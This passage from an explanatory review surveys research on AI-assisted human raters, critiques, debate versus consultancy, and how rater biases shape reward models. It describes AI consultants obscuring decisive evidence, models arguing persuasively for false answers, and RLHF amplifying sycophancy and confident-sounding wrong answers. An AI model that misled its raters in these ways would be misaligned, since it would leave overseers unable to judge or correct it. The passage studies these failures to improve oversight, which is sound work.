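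About 1,200 of the raters had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, and those with more favorable views of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong. Beck and colleagues did not measure confidence. They also had no group without suggestions, so their experiment shows which errors raters missed but not whether raters would have done better alone.

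Suggestions can also improve labels. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, asked 54 people to sort customers' messages to a phone company into 21 categories. Assisted raters saw the five categories that a model considered most probable, with a percentage beside each, and could open the full list. They were faster than unassisted raters and 6% more accurate. In one condition, the model's top choice was right for 44% of messages, and its top five included the right category for 86%. In another, these figures were 59% and 94%. Raters were about equally accurate in both conditions, which suggests that they used the list to narrow their options and then chose for themselves. A shortlist of five leaves raters much more to judge than a single verdict does.

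### Why adding a person can make the result worse

A rater who sees a suggested verdict is working with whoever or whatever produced it, and the rater usually makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

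The human-AI teams did better than people alone (average g = +0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (average g = −0.23). These averages cover very different experiments, so we can't tell from them how often a team beat its better partner. For tasks in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as raters do, the average compared with the better partner was −0.27. Adding explanations or the AI system's confidence made no significant difference.

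The team did better than either people or the AI system alone when people were the stronger partner (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same procedure on different material. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI system was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system.

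These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. In them, having a person make the final decision reduced accuracy on tasks where the AI system outperformed people. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so they probably outperform people on many more tasks. But an AI system that is better on average may still be worse on some items, and developers can try to send only those items to people.

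### Routing by the AI system's confidence

Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's chatbot and discarded any output in the wrong format. They used the most common verdict among the remaining outputs as the model's label, and the share of those outputs that agreed with it as the model's confidence. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unassisted raters.

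The model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority label from unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' majority label for those sentences and the model's label for the rest. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was small because the raters' labels replaced the model's on only 15% of the sentences, and were 11 points more accurate there.

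Routing works when people and the AI system make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a related result. Across more than 40,000 diagnoses, combining doctors' and AI systems' separate diagnoses was more accurate than using either kind alone. In both cases, people judged without seeing the AI system's answer, so they could not copy its mistakes.

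Routing also limits how much raters can improve accuracy. The model made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. No rater saw those sentences, so even perfect labels on the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which may make routing look slightly better than it would on new material.

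### Nine ways of assisting raters

The 280 routed sentences are a hard test for an AI assistant because it is worse at judging them than the people it assists. Jain and colleagues tested each of their nine displays on a separate group of about 72 raters, and a tenth group had no assistance. One display contained only the model's search results. Another added passages that the model had quoted word for word from those results. Six showed different combinations of the model's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the last was a debate.

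Only the search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy. Raters who saw them were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters (p = 0.023). One chart in the paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but only the appendix's 67.3% fits the breakdown below, which separates the sentences the model judged correctly from those it got wrong.

| Shown to raters | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all routed sentences |
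|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Quotations helped raters when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the model was right, but lowered their scores by about 16 points when it was wrong. That drop is the strongest statistical result in the comparison (p < 0.001).

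When the model was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence did significantly worse than unassisted raters, whether or not they also saw its reasoning. This happened even though the confidence was 62% or lower on every routed sentence and the display told raters to treat it as the likelihood that the verdict was correct. Showing the verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, but not significantly.

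Search results without selected quotations made little difference to accuracy, which was 68.7%. Raters spent longer on these than on any other display, so extra time alone cannot explain why quotations helped. The model's selection seems to have mattered. It picked out a few relevant sentences that raters might not have found among pages of results.

In the debate, raters saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly lower than that of unassisted raters and significantly lower than that of raters with quotations. Debate prevented over-reliance, since raters did no worse than usual when the model's own verdict was wrong. But they also did no better when it was right, and they may have ignored the material. The debate display contained twice as much text as the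 next longest display, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides. This is a weak version of debate, and other experiments have tested more developed ones.

Jain and colleagues asked raters how confident they were in each label, on a four-point scale, but did not analyze the answers. We therefore don't know from their study, the most detailed comparison of verdicts and evidence, whether quotations made raters overconfident. Quotations may well have had that effect, since clickable sources raised confidence about as much as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

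### Why quotations beat conclusions on these sentences

The model split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. Low confidence meant that repeated runs often gave opposite verdicts, so the model's conclusions on the routed sentences were unreliable. The quotations, however, came word for word from real web pages and could still be relevant. A rater who saw only the quotations took over from the model at the reasoning step, where it was performing poorly.

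The figures for unassisted raters show why following the verdict was a poor policy. On about 24% of the routed sentences, the rater would be right and the model wrong (39.5% × 61.5%). On about 17%, the model would be right and the rater wrong (60.5% × 28.7%). The rater was therefore right in about 58% of disagreements, so always switching to the model's verdict would lose more correct labels than it gained. To benefit from the verdict, raters would have to recognize the disagreements in which they were likely to be wrong.

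If raters always behaved as they did on the routed sentences, adding reasoning and verdicts would produce more accurate labels than quotations alone only if the assistant were right more than about 74% of the time. At the model's overall accuracy of 87.7%, raters would be right about 81% of the time with verdicts and 77% with quotations alone. Real raters might behave differently on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some of the more directive displays did better than quotations where the model was more confident.

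A developer whose model is right 87.7% of the time would still do better to use its labels directly than to pay raters who would reach 81% with its help. Verdicts raise raters' accuracy most when the AI system is accurate, which is when raters are least needed. On items that people can judge better than the AI system, its verdict is the part of its output most likely to mislead them.

The evidence for quotations is weaker than the evidence against verdicts. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unassisted group. If no display had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach p = 0.023 about one time in five. Quotations were significantly better than debate and than verdicts with confidence, but not than quotations with reasoning and verdicts. In further experiments, Jain and colleagues doubled raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their labels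 were right. Raters with quotations then scored 72.4% and unassisted raters 68.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reasoning and verdicts again did harm on the sentences the model got wrong, and the bonus did not reduce that harm.

### What changed as raters gained experience

To combine routing with quotations, Jain and colleagues collected more labels per sentence from 264 raters who all saw the quotations. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the routed sentences, and their majority was right on 84.5%. Since voting helped this much, the raters must have made many of their mistakes on different sentences, even though they had all read the same quotations. Using the majority labels for the routed sentences and the model's labels for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted raters and 87.7% for the model alone.

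Only part of the two-point improvement over unassisted routing is due to the quotations. Many of the raters who saw quotations also had more practice, because people from the earlier experiments could join this one, whereas the unassisted labels came from the first wave.

A later wave suggests that practice mattered a lot. By then, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the routed ones, up from 67.3%. Showing raters quotations no longer improved accuracy. Raters who saw the model's full output, including verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the routed sentences, significantly less often than unassisted raters.

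| Labels used for the routed sentences in the later wave | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of unassisted raters | 90.3% |
| Majority of raters with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Majority of raters with quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Majority of raters who also saw the model's confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters without assistance thus came within one point of the 91.3% result, with fewer votes per sentence. The raters had improved but the assistant had not, so a rater who followed its verdict now gave up a better judgment of their own. The raters may also have learned to find for themselves the kind of passage that the model had been quoting.

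Voting seems to have helped less when raters all saw the same suggested verdict, as we would expect from the invented example of 100 items. At the best threshold for each method, using majority labels instead of individual ones raised overall accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7% with quotations, but only from 89.0% to 89.2% with the model's full output. This is only weak evidence, because the differences are small and people could take part in more than one condition in this wave.

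A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore adopt it and find months later that the same raters would label more accurately without it. The developer can guard against this only by continuing to give raters some items without assistance and comparing the two sets of labels.

### How the scoring defines over-reliance

The finding that quotations did no harm depends on how Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance. They sorted sentences by the assistant's final verdict, even when raters never saw it. The quotations behind a wrong verdict might be excellent, irrelevant or misleading.

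A small average change could result from large effects in opposite directions. Suppose the quotations were sound for half the sentences with wrong verdicts and misleading for the other half. If sound quotations raised accuracy from 61.5% to 81.5% and misleading ones lowered it to 46.5%, the average would be 64.0%, which is what Jain and colleagues observed. Raters would then be over-relying on bad evidence about as much as other raters over-relied on bad verdicts. Researchers could test this by having experts grade the quotations without seeing the verdict, then comparing raters' accuracy on sentences with good and bad quotations.

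The gold label is another difficulty, because it determines when the assistant counts as wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI system's advice and once without. The researchers had trained the system on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays. Measured against the collection's labels, the advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

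Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the images without seeing those labels. The panel judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, the students were right 78.4% of the time without advice and 80.8% with it, and the difference was no longer significant. Most of the original gain had come from images the panel thought nobody could classify with confidence. If the AI system had learned mistakes in the collection's labels, a student who copied it would have received credit for repeating them.

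The panel's labels are not clearly better. Its members agreed only modestly before discussing the images (kappa of 0.38 on whether arthritis was present), and 27 images are too few to detect a small gain. But how Baltay and colleagues classified the indeterminate images determined whether the students appeared to rely on the AI system too much or too little.

Jain and colleagues' model learned from examples written by one group of trained fact-checkers, while a different group supplied the gold labels. This makes shared mistakes less likely than in the X-ray study. Still, the routed sentences are those on which the model's verdicts were least consistent, and some may have been hard for the fact-checkers too. If so, some verdicts counted as wrong were defensible, and some raters who appeared to over-rely on them had good reason to agree.

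## Critiques and debates as aids to raters

Explanations and suggested verdicts mostly support the answer that the rater is judging. Researchers have also tried showing raters the case against it. A critique lists alleged faults in the answer, often tied to particular lines, and need not propose a better one. In a debate, a second AI system makes the case against the answer while defending another. Most debate experiments compare debate with consultancy, which has no such opponent.

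### Why opposition might help

Raters could not find the error in the explanation about the Paris and Tokyo Olympics by reading it carefully, because the explanation left out the Paris Games of 1900. An opponent who knows about those Games only has to mention them, and the rater can then look up a single date. An opponent can therefore make an answer easy to check even when the explanation for it does not.

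Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, also expected it to change what AI systems argue. If training rewards a system for winning debates, and its opponent can expose false claims, making false claims becomes a poor strategy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that this works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A refutation may require expertise that the rater lacks. The rater may also find both sides equally convincing, in which case the debate would not change accuracy.

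A critique has the opposite bias to an explanation, since it gives only reasons to reject the answer. Its value depends on how often the critic reports errors in sound answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and a critic reports an error in 16 of those 20 and in 16 of the 80 sound answers. Half of its reports are then correct, so a report raises the probability of an error from 20% to 50%. If the critic instead reported errors in 64 of the sound answers, only 16 of its 80 reports would be correct, and a report would leave the probability at 20%. Such a critic would be useful only if the rater could check its reports.

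### Critics trained to find bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's test of critiques on code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to quote suspect lines and say what was wrong with them.

Training it required human ratings of critiques, and a rater who does not know where the bugs are will struggle to tell a good critique from a bad one. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid programmers to put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The programmers had access to a critic model and were asked to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code on whether they caught the known bug, missed other serious problems, or included invented or trivial problems.

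Raters agreed more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less. The bug description probably improved the labels, because it gave raters part of the answer.

Raters preferred model-written critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they wrote fewer comments than CriticGPT and sometimes did not know the programming library involved.

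CriticGPT also reported many more trivial or non-existent problems than the reviewers. The more problems a critique reported, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and picking one by its reward-model score plus a bonus for length. They did not know which balance would produce the best labels.

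In another test, reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often deleted comments but less often added any. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and much more comprehensive than those reviewers wrote unaided. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than the unaided ones. The reviewers therefore did not simply accept what the model wrote, and they contributed mainly by removing false claims.

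The test closest to ordinary rating used ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large sample of this data, most of it not code, and had people review the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% of them similarly poorly.

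In that comparison, the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the difference does not show that critiques made raters four times as good at finding errors. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, including all those that a second rater would have marked down anyway, the rate among flagged answers would be 24% even if no critique changed anyone's mind. Some reviewers may also have marked down good answers because of the critiques, and there were no gold labels to check against. But CriticGPT was at least useful for choosing which labels to recheck.

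McAleese and colleagues did not measure raters' confidence or train a model on labels made with critiques. They warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new ones that all raters share. The work is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the programs were short.

To address how critiques themselves should be checked, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) studies critiques of critiques, written by people and by AI systems. Raters are instructed to focus on errors that affect the final judgment and may leave out minor issues, which should reduce trivial complaints.

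### Debates about stories the rater has not read

The early debate experiments used questions about long science-fiction stories. Someone who has read the story can answer them, while someone who has not must rely on what others say about it.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 people a story and 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about it. Professional writers had prepared a short argument for each answer, with up to three quotations. People who saw the quotations were more accurate than people who had only the story, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Jain and colleagues later found that quotations also helped raters in fact-checking, but a model's conclusions did not.

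The writers of those arguments had not responded to each other, so a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. Its 16 raters, chosen for performing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations alone, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments also made raters confidently wrong more often and confidently right less often. This pattern disappeared when the researchers changed the incentives so that abstaining was the better choice unless a rater was at least 75% sure.

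Michael and colleagues obtained a better result by not letting raters read the story at all. Nineteen people, most of them university debaters, took turns debating and rating. The debaters could read the story, and the interface marked their quotations as genuine. Raters saw only the arguments and those quotations, which revealed up to 1.8% of the story per round. They stated a probability for each answer and decided when to stop, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities and deducted a small penalty for each extra round.

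Raters were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so that raters could receive the same amount of material per round in both conditions. In 52% of the errors after consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the errors after debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. Better debaters should make errors from such omissions rarer, while better consultants should cause more errors by obscuring evidence. After debates, raters' stated probabilities were fairly well calibrated overall but too high when the raters were very sure.

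Michael and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy has weaknesses. They added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead of people, debate and consultancy gave similar results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used stronger AI debaters in a similar set-up with hidden stories and found that debate beat consultancy for both human and AI judges, with people reaching 88% accuracy.

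Access to the story probably explains much of the difference between these studies. Parrish and colleagues' raters could consult the story and were right about three quarters of the time without arguments, so a debate had to add something they could not find themselves. In the later studies, the raters knew only what the debaters or the consultant told them. A dishonest consultant could leave out the decisive passage, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote it. The later studies therefore show that two competing selections of evidence are better than one, but not that a debate is better than direct access to the source.

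### Claims about which people have strong views

Two newer studies recorded accuracy and confidence before and after the arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on the pandemic, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Participants judged a claim before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and participants could not open either.

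| Measure | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Participants' initial Brier scores were slightly worse than 0.25, the score for always stating 50% confidence. Debate improved the scores to slightly better than 0.25, while consultancy made them much worse, even though it hardly changed participants' accuracy. Among participants with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, consultancy raised their confidence by 20 points and debate by 10. Participants were still overconfident after debates, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

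Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for people with mainstream views. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% after consultancy, and they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debate sessions. People with skeptical views improved under both methods, and the difference between the two was not significant. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 percentage points.

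All 68 participants in Rahman and colleagues' study first took part in consultancy. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate group was therefore more practised and probably more careful. Its accuracy and Brier score before the debates were close to those for consultancy, so its members did not know much more about the claims. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, which would make debate look more effective than it is.

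### Unfamiliar scientific developments

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided that problem by using different people for each method. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. In one pair of statements, about American policy in the 1970s, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements, and participants were told not to look anything up.

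The main comparison is between people who read a debate and people who had a consultancy session. The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

| Measure | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence before, out of 100 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
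| Average confidence after, out of 100 | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points and confidence by 10, so the gap between them narrowed. Consultancy raised confidence by 16 points and left accuracy about the same. Raters reported confidence on a scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", not as a probability, so changes in confidence are more informative than its levels.

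The study's best evidence that debate helped people tell true statements from false ones comes from who switched answers. After debates, people who had been wrong were more than three times as likely to switch as people who had been right, whereas after consultancy both were about equally likely to switch. The debate group started well below 50% accuracy, so guessing at random the second time would also have improved its score, but it would have made about half of the initially right people switch, and only 4 of 38 did.

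Debate did not fully overcome mistaken beliefs. Among people who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44%. The groups were so small that the difference between the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could by itself be due to chance. Consultancy participants exchanged messages with the AI system, while debate participants read a finished transcript, so some of the extra confidence after consultancy could come from having taken part in a conversation.

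People's confidence after reading a debate was somewhat informative about whether they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled the participants who had read debates in the debate and group-discussion experiments. Overall, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those who reported confidence of 85 or more.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for instance, they might be asked about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because people did about as well as those who answered the debated question. But the uncertainty range for that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points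 better, so the study doesn't show whether people had learned something general or only which side won.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether combining judgments would help. After 216 people had read debates and given their individual judgments, the researchers sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read about the same question, and calculated how each group would have voted. Majority votes rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant, but after the debate, weighted voting got only two more groups right than majority voting (47 instead of 45). When real groups discussed a debate after reading it, accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

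Debate can also mislead. In an experiment with 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that argument style unrelated to correctness moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026).

### AI judges in place of people

Debates take time to read, and many researchers have used AI models instead of people as judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. But it consistently beat having the judge answer directly only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

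Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges were just as mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this was not statistically significant, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of AI judges did not help. The bigger models may already have been able to answer most of the questions, so a debate could add little and could still lead them to change correct answers. The small model may be too weak to evaluate the arguments. Neither explanation is certain, because the models differ in many other ways.

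Other material can produce the opposite result. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right on 78.5% of claims after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that helps human raters will help AI judges, or the reverse.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses debate to produce training labels. A weak AI judge sees a problem and a proposed answer, and in the debate condition it also sees a critic's stance or argument. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong. The same requirement is reasonable for human raters, since a critic that knows less than the rater will mostly add false criticisms.

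### From experiments to ordinary rating

The human studies indicate that hearing both sides is better than hearing one when raters cannot check the source and an AI system is as likely to defend a false answer as a true one. Ordinary rating differs from these conditions in several ways, some of which favor consultancy.

The most important difference between consultancy experiments and real use is how often the AI system is wrong. Researchers assign consultants the false side half the time to make the comparison with debate fair, and Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. Real models usually defend the answer they produced, and on many tasks most of those answers are right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable assistant, with no opponent, did substantially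 better than the assistant alone or people alone.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If people always behaved this way, consultancy would match the 70.1% accuracy of debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, participants would be right about 79% of the time.

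As with explanations, though, average accuracy does not measure how many errors raters catch. Suppose such a model gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and raters who see a debate correctly judge 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The table applies Rahman and colleagues' figures to this case.

| | Wrong answers rejected, out of 10 | Right answers rejected, out of 90 | Accuracy |
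|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Consultancy | about 4 | about 14 | 79% |
| Debate | about 7 | about 27 | 70% |

Debate would catch nearly twice as many errors as consultancy, but raters would also reject nearly twice as many right answers. With either method, only about one rejection in five would be correct. A developer could use debate to find answers worth a second look, but would get worse labels by treating each verdict as final. The calculation assumes that raters would not adapt, but if they knew that the model was usually right, they might reject fewer answers and so catch fewer errors.

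*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on two studies of people overseeing an AI system, stresses how hard it is to help raters who have already seen the system's output and know the system is usually right. In the debate experiments, by contrast, neither side starts with an advantage, and raters have no record of past success to rely on.

These experiments are only informative if the consultants and debaters also argue well for false answers. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who could not program judged what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project because the models argued too badly for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes on hard ones, whichever side they were on. One consultant insisted that the code was following a "metaphorical" interpretation. Raters did well even with a single consultant, so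 an opponent could add little. The researchers do not count this as evidence against debate, since more capable models may lie more convincingly.

Rahman and colleagues' participants also could not open the sources that the AI systems cited, and Carro and colleagues' participants could not search the web, whereas many real raters can do both. Results were less encouraging in studies where raters had more of the evidence. Arguments did not help Parrish and colleagues' raters, and debate did not beat unassisted work in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. No experiment with current models and raters who can check the source has yet compared a debate with the same evidence presented without arguments.

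Debates are also slow. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, while Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to answer a question about a long passage. In the time one debated label takes, a developer might collect three or four ordinary ones and take a majority vote.

Finally, these experiments all used questions with one right answer. In a debate over the coffee query, both sides could be right about different users. The rater might learn from their arguments that the choice depends on the user's health, but would still need information about the user.

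## What rater errors do to reward models

A reward model fits one set of scores to thousands of labels, so it can end up more accurate than the raters who made them, or less accurate. Which of these happens depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors share a pattern the model can learn.

### Random errors

Suppose a rater who prefers one response records the other by mistake with probability e, whatever the responses say. If d is the true gap r(A) − r(B), response A wins when the rater prefers it and records that properly, or prefers B and slips:

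P(A recorded as better) = (1 − e) × σ(d) + e × (1 − σ(d)) = e + (1 − 2e) × σ(d)

When e is below one half, this probability rises with d, so the better response wins most comparisons. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the worse response wins most comparisons.

The mistakes do shrink the gaps. Without them, a true gap of 2 would give A 88% of the labels. At e = 20%, the rate that would explain how often the chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contradicted their own earlier choices, A gets only 73%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. No response can win more than 80% of the time at that rate, so a direct comparison never shows a gap above 1.4.

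Even so, random mistakes don't change the ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley-Terry model, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others, called the Borda count after a voting rule. If random mistakes reverse each choice with probability e, an average of w becomes e + (1 − 2e)w, which keeps the order the same as long as e is below one half.

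Random mistakes increase the number of labels developers need. When the responses are close, a random error rate of e multiplies the amount by which A's share exceeds 50% by 1 − 2e. Detecting this smaller margin takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is about 2.8 times as many if 20% of labels are mistaken and 25 times as many if 40% are.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models became less accurate only gradually as random labels replaced the original ones. They chose the better response in 80% of test pairs when 25% of the labels were replaced, 76% when half were, and 72% when 75% were. Accuracy fell close to chance, at 53%, only when every label was random. A random label is still right about half the time, so even replacing 75% of the labels adds errors to only about three in eight. Accuracy fell most on hard chat comparisons, which depend on subtle distinctions. It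 dropped from 68% to 55% between the 25% and 75% conditions, compared with a drop from 93% to 87% on ordinary chat comparisons.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose raters also lean towards some feature f of a response, such as its length, and b is the strength of that lean:

P(A recorded as better) = σ(d + b(f(A) − f(B))) = σ([r(A) + b f(A)] − [r(B) + b f(B)])

The right-hand side is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with r + bf in place of r. The best-fitting reward model therefore adds b to r for every unit of f. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of b more precise.

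Even a large bias of this kind can have little effect on accuracy. Suppose each pair has one correct and one incorrect response, and being correct is worth 1. Half of all responses have a confident tone, whether or not they are correct, and raters treat that tone as worth another 1. Unbiased raters would choose the correct response 73% of the time, and these raters choose it 71% of the time. Random mistakes on about 4% of labels would reduce accuracy by the same amount. But random mistakes would not make the reward model favor a confident tone, whereas training on the biased labels makes it score a confident wrong answer as highly as a hesitant right one.

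Training a language model on those scores enlarges the effect. Under the standard RLHF objective, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If 20% of the original model's answers sound confident, 65% will after training with β = 0.5, and 97% with β = 0.2. The ideal model would also become correct more often, but a real one may change its tone much more easily than it learns the answers.

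Assertive tone was one of the first such features researchers measured. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared paid raters' error reports with their own careful checks. Raters missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although this may be because good answers deserve a firmer tone. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since one model can differ from others in many ways.

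In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long exposure to distressing material could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. This is a hypothesis, and they present no new data from raters. Averaging labels would preserve such a shift even if each rater judged independently. If the raters' errors were also correlated, each additional label would add less information. The paper also summarizes a formal analysis of sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes. In that analysis, whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic depends on whether the original model's responses that endorse the user's belief tend to get higher learned rewards than its other responses. The same test would apply to any feature that raters favor.

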